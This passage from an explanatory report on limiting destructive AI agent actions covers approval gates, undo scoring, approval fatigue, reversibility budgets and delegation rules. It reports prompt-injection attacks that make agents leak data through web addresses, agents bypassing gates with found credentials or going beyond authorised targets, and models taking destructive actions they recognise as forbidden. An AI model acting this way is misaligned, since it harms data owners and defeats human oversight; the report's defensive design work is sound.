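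A gate also has to control access to credentials, or an agent could bypass it with any token it finds. One solution is to give the agent a read-only credential and keep the write credential inside the gate, which uses it only for allowed calls. The platform then rejects any write the agent attempts with its own credential.

Agents that start other agents need a further rule. Tallam limits each agent to the permissions that everyone above it in the chain has. If a planning agent can only read the orders database, an agent it starts can't write to that database, whatever its own token allows. Tallam also wants the gate to fail closed, so no action goes ahead if the check is unavailable. Staff therefore need a separate credential for emergencies when the gate is down.

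In Tallam's prototype, each automatic decision took less than ten microseconds. The prototype covers only the decision-making core, and Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents. Still, waiting for a person to approve an action will usually cause far more delay than the software.

### A class-based gate on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested capture before action by replaying 2,158 recorded runs, and they used the same replay to compare several approval rules. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each call, they worked out whether a rule would have stopped it for approval. They didn't run the agents again, so the replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

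The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs that contained planted instructions. In 29 of those, the researchers could link the attack to a particular action.

| Approval rule | Attack actions stopped (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Class-based gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Class-based gate that treats web reading as harmless | 18 | 1,891 |

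The class-based gate did not reduce the approval burden. It made nine more requests than the simple read/write rule, an increase of about 0.5%.

The gate stopped 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, and all 11 depended on how the researchers modelled web reading. Fetching a web page sends its address to an outside server, and an attacker can get an agent to include private data in that address. The gate therefore raises a web request to R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Without this adjustment, the gate stopped as many attack actions as the read/write rule, with four fewer approval requests.

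The result is a reason to monitor apparently harmless tools for disclosure. It is weaker evidence about accidental deletions, because the attacks came from planted instructions, whereas most of the agents in the known data losses were trying to help. Also, pausing an action for approval prevents harm only if the person rejects it.

Both rules would have required many approvals. The class-based gate would have interrupted more than one in five of the 8,761 calls in ordinary runs. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that the agents had completed successfully would have needed no approval.

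### POLAR: scoring the way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that looks for a way to undo each action before allowing it. A person first uses five relations to describe every tool that changes something. Each relation gives a step a score between 0 and 1. In the table, *w* is the person's confidence in the description, and the examples are invented.

| Relation | Example | Score |
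|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | Attach a disk, then detach it | *w* |
| Reversible within a limit | Delete a volume that can come back for 48 hours | *w* while the limit holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Cancel a booking for a fee | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible use | Spend a single-use voucher | 0 |
| Outside side effect | Email a customer | 0 |

The software builds a sequence of undo steps and gives it the score of its weakest step:

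score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

POLAR vetoes any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence. Suppose a change needs two undo steps. One has an exact inverse and scores 1. The other is a compensation with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. The whole sequence also scores 0.855, so the change passes. If the change also emailed a customer, the score would drop to 0 and POLAR would veto it.

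In practice, the formula gave only four different scores across the 979 approved plans that Kang and colleagues examined: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. POLAR also doesn't run the proposed undo sequence. If the person describing a tool forgets an irreversible effect, the gate can approve an action that nobody can undo.

The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six models, all small or dated by current standards, and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and method. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task reward, a score from 0 to 1, compared with no gate.

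| Domain | Models that improved (of six) | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | 0.182 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.119 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 | 0.029 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.242 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| Telecom | 3 | 0.053 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.060 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

Reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations. The two strongest models, gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, did worse in five of their six combinations, which is discouraging for an organisation with a capable agent.

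Task reward measures how well the agent did its assigned job, not how much harm the gate prevented. An agent might score well because the gate blocked every change in a task where the right response was to change nothing, or score badly because the gate blocked a change the customer wanted. In the retail tests, the most frequently blocked actions included returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are often entitled to request. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or authorised, so there is no way to tell from the results how many of the vetoes were correct.

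One comparison suggests that much of the airline gain came from refusing changes. Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, and no airline tool had one, so the gate vetoed nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same tests. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the results give no sign that finding undo sequences helped. The researchers also built a version that asks the customer for confirmation instead of refusing. That would be a more useful comparison for most organisations, but they withheld its results because their records conflicted.

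### How many approvals a million calls would need

An organisation could require approval only for irreversible actions. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, which gives a rough idea of how common such actions might be. The company randomly sampled calls to its public API and had Claude classify each one using the surrounding instructions and conversation. Sending an email to a customer, for example, counted as irreversible.

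At that rate, a million calls would include about 8,000 irreversible ones. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take a person about 67 hours. The class-based gate in the replay, which also required approval for compensable and hard-to-recover actions, would make about 217,000 requests per million calls, which would take roughly 1,800 hours to review. The two figures come from very different kinds of work, so the ratio between them is only indicative, but it does show that the choice of threshold greatly affects review time.

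The 0.8% figure has several weaknesses besides the limited information in a single call. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the classifications against the underlying data. The classifier couldn't distinguish live systems from tests. The sample consists of calls rather than tasks, so tasks with many steps count more heavily. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that only manages databases could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

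Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of calls, and considers this an upper bound. If people are involved in irreversible calls at the same rate, at least 2,160 of the 8,000 would happen with nobody involved. Anthropic didn't report a separate rate for irreversible calls, and people may well supervise riskier calls more closely. But involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, and mistakes in complex infrastructure work could be the hardest to repair.

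### Approving without reading

Approval is worth little if the person giving it doesn't read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same post describes a more convincing experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command would not actually have run.

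| | Dangerous commands stopped (of 1,053) |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89%) |
| Both | 137 |
| Neither | 110 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Having testers also review the commands that auto mode allowed would have added little, because they stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

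The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful with a database their business depended on. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic gate does better. Even so, the gap is very large, and 17% is a poor result for people who had seen few prompts.

Frequent prompts also encourage people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

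An automatic gate avoids approval fatigue but still makes mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without realising that the agent would overwrite the change's history.

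Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its own experiment, unless those reviews are rarer and more careful than the usual prompts. The form of the request may matter, since users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections will be about preference rather than safety, but people are at least reading the plans.

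An organisation could let an agent make restorable changes freely, block destructive changes it never needs to make, and group the rest into a plan that requires approval. The approval request should name the resource, list what will be deleted, and give the time and location of the newest copy that staff can restore. Grigorev might not have approved Terraform's destroy command if the request had shown that the command would delete the live course database and its snapshots.

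### Do newer models avoid destructive actions?

A model that proposes fewer destructive actions would leave fewer for people and gates to check. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. These actions included losing data, gaining excessive access and making unauthorised transactions.

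Another OpenAI test gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test resembles what happened at PocketOS, where an agent that couldn't finish its task looked for another way.

A system with no failures in testing can still fail in use. As a rule of thumb, no failures in 1,000 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, up to about 24 of 8,000 irreversible calls would fail, and a live system may differ from the test in ways that make failures more likely. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI has since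 replaced the model, and it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes two tests for destructive behaviour, one with a synthetic backend and one based on resampled Claude Code sessions. In June, Anthropic wrote that the newer Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model internally represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Another written rule may not help much in such cases, because the model already represents the action as forbidden and takes it anyway.

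Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI uses in addition to relying on the model's own restraint. The system checks an agent's reasoning and actions for warning signs, such as destructive changes nobody requested, and can pause or end the work. A monitor can stop a deletion that takes effect with a single request only if it acts before the platform receives that request.

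## Setting a reversibility budget before delegating

An approval gate or monitor checks one action at a time, so it can allow a hundred small actions whose combined effect nobody would have approved. A reversibility budget limits the total effect in advance. The term has no standard definition, and some researchers call much the same thing an irreversibility budget. Published versions differ mainly in what they count toward the total.

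### Meanings in use

The simplest reversibility budget limits the number of irreversible actions an agent may take, for example to one per session. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a refinement for military agents that gives each tool call an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. The agent pauses for a person's authorisation when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. A group of agents also has a joint limit. In Sahoo's invented example, eight surveillance drones each have a limit of 5 points, but their joint limit is 25.

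Each call scores at most 1, so no single call can use more than a fifth of a drone's budget. An infrastructure agent with the same limit could delete five production databases before it had to pause. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, objects more generally to counting actions, because a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract would each use one unit.

An organisation can instead approve a sum of money, as Waghmare and Sufi suggest for compensable (R2) actions. If cancelling a reserved server costs $12, a budget of $120 a month covers ten mistaken reservations. The organisation should charge the agent's budget the cancellation fee rather than the server's full price, because the fee is what a mistake costs. In Mohammadi's simulation of purchasing agents, a budget that charged for the loss likely to remain after recovery allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a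 limit on face value. Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs included no such budget, so it doesn't show how many approvals one would save.

*Revisable by Design* defines a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse ÷ all tools available for the task

An agent with ten tools, one of which permanently deletes volumes, has a ratio (ρ) of 0.9. The paper infers that a task of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions that can't be fully undone, or five in a 50-step task. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but an agent might never call the deletion tool, or might call it first. Adding 20 read-only tools would also raise the ratio to 0.97 without making the agent any safer. The ratio is useful for comparing two sets of tools before work starts, but it doesn't limit what the agent does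 with them.

Other versions limit expected or likely loss. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes pricing each action before it runs and charging that price to a reserve. If the reserve can't cover an action, the agent takes a safer default action or the request goes to a person. Mohammadi keeps one account for all of an organisation's agents.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) avoids money altogether. It gives each proposed repair a rollback confidence:

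confidence = 1 − (share of the widest possible impact) × (1 − ease of reversal)

A repair runs automatically if its confidence score reaches a set threshold. The paper rates a configuration rollback at 0.90 for ease of reversal and a restart at 0.10, based on 30 hand-labelled recoveries. It measures impact relative to the widest repair proposed in the same incident, so the widest repair scores the same whether it affects two servers or two thousand. The method also keeps no running total across repairs, so it is an approval rule rather than a budget.

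### How far the comparison with error budgets goes

A reversibility budget, like an error budget, is a number that an organisation agrees on before anything goes wrong. It works only if exceeding it has a consequence. Under *The CASE Framework* (2026), an organisation gives its agents more freedom while plenty of their error budget remains, moves work back towards human review as the budget runs down, and stops expanding their freedom once it is gone. The budget counts scope violations and policy breaches as well as ordinary failures. These events are common enough to measure, so they can give an early warning.

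Downtime accumulates gradually, so a team that has used 30 of the 43 minutes in its error budget can halt releases and keep the rest. An agent that deletes a database can cause a loss many times larger than its entire reversibility budget with one request, even if it had used none of that budget before. A reversibility budget therefore has to rely on estimates made beforehand instead of the measurements an error budget can use.

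### Expected loss for the orders database

The expected-loss version can be worked through for the mug shop's orders database. All the numbers here are invented.

monthly loss = actions × chance of a destructive mistake × [(1 − *r*) × *C* + *r* × *D*]

Here *r* is the chance of recovering the data, *C* is the loss if recovery fails, and *D* is the cost of a successful recovery. Suppose the agent makes 200 changes a month, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the database. Losing the orders for good would cost $500,000 and recovering them would cost $10,000.

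| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes a month | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average cost of a mistake | $255,000 | $19,800 |
| Expected monthly loss | $5,100 | $396 |
| Part due to failed recoveries | $5,000 | $200 |
| Part due to successful recoveries | $100 | $196 |

Raising the chance of recovery from 50% to 98% saves an average of $4,704 a month, so if the shop cares only about averages, it should pay no more than that each month for the improvement. At 98%, almost half of the remaining loss is the cost of successful recoveries, so making restores cheaper and faster would help about as much as adding more copies.

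The shop can also use the estimate to decide whether requiring approval is worthwhile. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends human review only when the expected loss justifies its cost. For the shop, the expected loss per change is $25.50 with poor recovery and $1.98 with good recovery. Suppose a review costs $2 of someone's time and catches 13.6% of dangerous changes, the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Each review would prevent about $3.47 in expected losses with poor recovery, but only 27 cents with good recovery. On these averages, the shop should review every change until its recovery improves.

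The least certain number is the chance of a destructive mistake. At 1 in 10,000 changes, the agent has about a 79% chance of getting through a year without destroying the database. An agent three times as error-prone would still have about a 50% chance, so the shop can learn little from a year without a destructive mistake. By the usual rule of thumb, it would need about 30,000 changes without one to support a rate as low as 1 in 10,000, which would take more than 12 years at 200 changes a month. If the true rate were 0.3%, the expected loss would be $11,880 a month even with good recovery.

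The chance of recovery is easier to test. About 150 successful restores in a row would support a failure rate of no more than 2%, and a daily automated test would reach that number in five months. But those tests don't show whether someone will notice the mistake before the copies expire, so the shop should set *r* lower than the test results alone suggest.

### A cap on the worst single loss

The $396 is an average. In most months the shop would lose nothing, but a failed recovery would cost it $500,000. The chance of that happening in a given year is about 1 in 200 with *r* at 0.98 and about 1 in 9 with *r* at 0.5. A four-person business might not survive such a loss, even if its average loss is low.

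The shop therefore needs a separate cap on the worst single loss, perhaps $50,000, and it should calculate that loss assuming its main safeguard has failed. If the soft delete fails but a nightly copy in another account survives, the shop might lose a day's orders and spend longer on the restore, at a total cost of $25,000, which is within the cap. But if one credential can destroy both the soft-deleted data and the nightly copy, the worst loss is still $500,000, and the agent shouldn't have that credential, however unlikely a mistake is.

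A limit based on percentiles can hide the same problem. Mohammadi's simulation charges each purchase at the 95th percentile of the loss that could remain after recovery. If the shop charged for a database deletion this way and recovery worked 98% of the time, the charge would be $10,000, because the half-million-dollar loss occurs only in the worst 2% of cases. Mohammadi acknowledges that this may be the wrong measure and mentions expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst cases. Averaging across the worst 5% would give $206,000, which would warn the shop of the risk much better.

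### Mistakes that happen together

If the shop had ten such databases, each with its own agent, the formula would give an expected loss of $3,960 a month. That average would be correct even if the agents tended to make the same mistake at once, provided recovery worked as well as it does for a single database. It probably wouldn't, because staff who could restore one database before its copies expired might have to restore ten in the same time. Atlassian faced a similar problem when it had practised restoring a few sites but had to restore hundreds.

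Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A sudden price rise then gave all of them a reason to buy. Every purchase passed the checks on individual orders, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit. A shared budget kept the company within its limit in every run.

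The budget allowed only 14% of purchases during the rush, and afterwards ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Doubling the budget let more purchases through, but the company then exceeded its limit in a third of the runs. An emergency stop that reacted to losses did worse than the budget because it acted only after the money was gone.

The budget also depended on correct charges. When charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the price rise also reduced the share of each purchase that the company could recover, from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, and the account still appeared to be within budget. Charging too much blocked useful work, but somebody would notice the blocked work. An organisation unsure how much to charge should therefore choose a high figure.

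These results come from a simulation with invented prices, but there is some evidence that agents do act alike. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public test suites and found that when several agents met the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same outside action. Accidental mistakes may be less uniform, though agents that share a model and a faulty configuration file could easily repeat one another's errors.

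A shared credential makes the estimate even less reliable. If ten agents each have a $10,000 budget but use the same token, the token's real limit is $100,000, and the platform's log may not show which agent spent it. The organisation should count each action against a budget for the token as well as the agent's own, and preferably issue separate tokens. If the shared token can delete backups, a single mistake can destroy both the database and the chance of recovery, as PocketOS's owner believed had happened. The formula's *r* would then be close to zero.

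Lost messages can also cause overspending. Suppose an agent has $100 left and sends an $80 refund, but the reply never arrives. If the software treats the refund as failed and returns the $80 to the budget, the agent can send another refund, and both may go through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that reserves the maximum charge before sending a request. To prevent overspending, the software has to keep that sum reserved until it can confirm the outcome. The method stayed within budget in tests that included crashes, repeated messages and late completions.

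### A delegation rule for each class

The budget needs conditions that staff can check before they give an agent write access. The table combines them into a rule for each reversibility class. Its intervals are examples, and an organisation with fast-changing data might choose shorter ones.

| Class | Required window | Separate copy | Last successful test | Credential | Approval | Named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
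| R0, no effect | None | None | None | Read-only | None | Whoever runs the agent |
| R1, restorable | Long enough to notice the mistake and start restoring | Old versions that the agent can restore but not erase | Restore within 90 days | Can write, but can't purge or shorten the window | None; the agent notifies the owner | Whoever reads the notices |
| R2, compensable | Until the deadline for compensation | A record of each action and how to compensate for it | Compensation within 90 days | Limited amount per action | None within the approved sum | Whoever approved the sum |
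| R3, hard to recover | As for R1 | One that no credential within the agent's reach can delete | Full restore within 30 days | One resource, with no right to change its protections | Each action | Someone who can restore it, and a deputy |
| R4, irreversible | No window would help | No copy would help | No test is possible | Held by the gate | A person authorises each action | Whoever accepts the loss |

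For the orders database, deletion is R3 only while the soft delete and the encryption key are in place. If the shop can't show a successful restore from the past 30 days, it should treat deletion as R4. The price and loss caps apply in addition to the table, so even with an approved sum for R2 actions, the agent can't take a single action that would exceed either cap.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* pairs each agent's list of permitted actions with a list of prohibited ones. The last of its twelve kinds of action is creating other agents and granting them credentials, and it describes the effect as amplifying. Such an action may be easy to reverse, since staff can revoke a credential in seconds, but the new agent could have used up the whole budget by then. The shop should prohibit the action unless the new agent draws on the same budget.

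The person who assigns a class shouldn't benefit from it being low. *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) warns that people who write a tool tend to call it reversible because that means less trouble for them. The post recommends at least two reviewers, one from outside the team that owns the tool.

Approvals also use up people's time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a budget, alongside money and risk. If the owner of the orders database can spare two hours a week and needs ten minutes to check a plan properly, the agent can have twelve plans approved a week. If it needs 40, it will either wait or get approvals from an owner who has stopped reading the plans. The shop could add protections that move some changes into a lower class, or it could delegate less.

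### When permission lapses

A restore test should affect what the agent may do. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends that each mandatory check have a stated input, a clear definition of pass and fail, a version, an owner and an action to take on failure. For the shop's restore test, the input could be last night's backup. The test passes if the backup loads within four hours and contains yesterday's orders. If it fails, the agent loses write access to the database until a later test passes.

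Write access should also lapse in several other cases:

- The last successful test is older than the rule allows.
- Backups stop, or someone shortens the retention window.
- The host changes what a deletion does.
- The named owner leaves and nobody takes over.
- Someone replaces the agent's model or widens its credential, since the earlier estimate of its mistakes may no longer apply.
- The agent has spent its budget.

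A credential that expires daily can enforce this. A program outside the agent renews it each morning only if every condition holds, so the agent also loses access if that program breaks. Sahoo's drones follow a similar rule. If a scheduled check-in with the operator fails, they may take only reversible actions until contact returns. An infrastructure agent might lose access halfway through a change, so staff need a way to finish or reverse the work themselves.

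Resetting the budget on a schedule can let losses add up. When Mohammadi spread a series of purchases over three periods, a budget that reset each period let through 72% of them. A shop that resets its budget every month could likewise accept a small permanent loss every month. It should also keep a yearly total, because resetting the budget doesn't recover lost orders. If the agent needs to exceed the budget, the owner can approve and record a separate exception. Raising the ordinary limit instead would hide how much extra risk the shop had taken.

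### Published guidance and reported practice

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 paper from the non-profit Partnership on AI, bases the strength of monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility and what the agent's design allows it to do. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Treating these actions as irreversible is a sensible default for an agent nobody has assessed. But this approach gives no credit for a tested copy of the data, so it doesn't encourage organisations to make one.

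The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated in June), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, goes further towards a budget. It includes reversibility in its risk assessment and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. For an agent that otherwise works alone, its examples of steps that need approval are deleting a database and making a payment above a predefined amount. The organisation chooses that amount, which applies to each payment separately. The framework also recommends monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal whether they are approving requests without reading them.

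Pillar Security's *Irreversible Agent Actions Without Rollback Path* is closer to the delegation rule. The company recommends classifying actions by reversibility, adding soft deletes and undo windows, and testing rollback paths. It maps the risk of irreversible actions to ASI02 in the list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system of agents that repair a very large network, with a similar limit on individual actions. The system blocks any action that could affect more than a set number of services or customers. It also saves a device's configuration before changing it, and restores that configuration automatically if checks after the change fail.

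None of these is a running total. Mohammadi compared existing controls and found none that kept a single balance for different kinds of loss across many agents. Card and trading limits already do this for money, but there is little experience of applying the idea to databases.

### Whether safeguards encourage riskier delegation

A shop with good backups may be tempted to let its agent do more. In the worked example, raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.98 would let the shop delegate almost 13 times as many changes, about 2,575 a month, before its expected loss returned to $5,100. At that rate the agent would destroy the database about three times a year. If the backups were worse than the shop believed and *r* was still 0.5, the expected loss would be about $66,000 a month.

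The objection is therefore serious, and the known incidents give it some support. Grigorev had nightly snapshots when he let his agent run Terraform's destroy command, and nobody can know whether he would have been more careful without them. But people also delegate more even when their safeguards stay the same. In Anthropic's data, experienced users let the agent act without asking about twice as often as new users did. Withholding backups would leave those users with the same habits and less chance of recovery. *Beyond Code Generation* points out that delegating too little also has a cost, when an expensive engineer spends the day on repetitive work that an agent could do safely.

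A shop that adds a safeguard may be tempted to give its agent more work. It can limit that temptation by setting its loss budget before adding the safeguard, and by counting the safeguard only after restore tests have passed. The owner should then decide separately whether to expand the agent's work, one class of action at a time, because a better database backup doesn't make it safer to let the agent send email. The cap on the worst single loss should stay the same, because better odds of recovery don't reduce what the shop loses when recovery fails.
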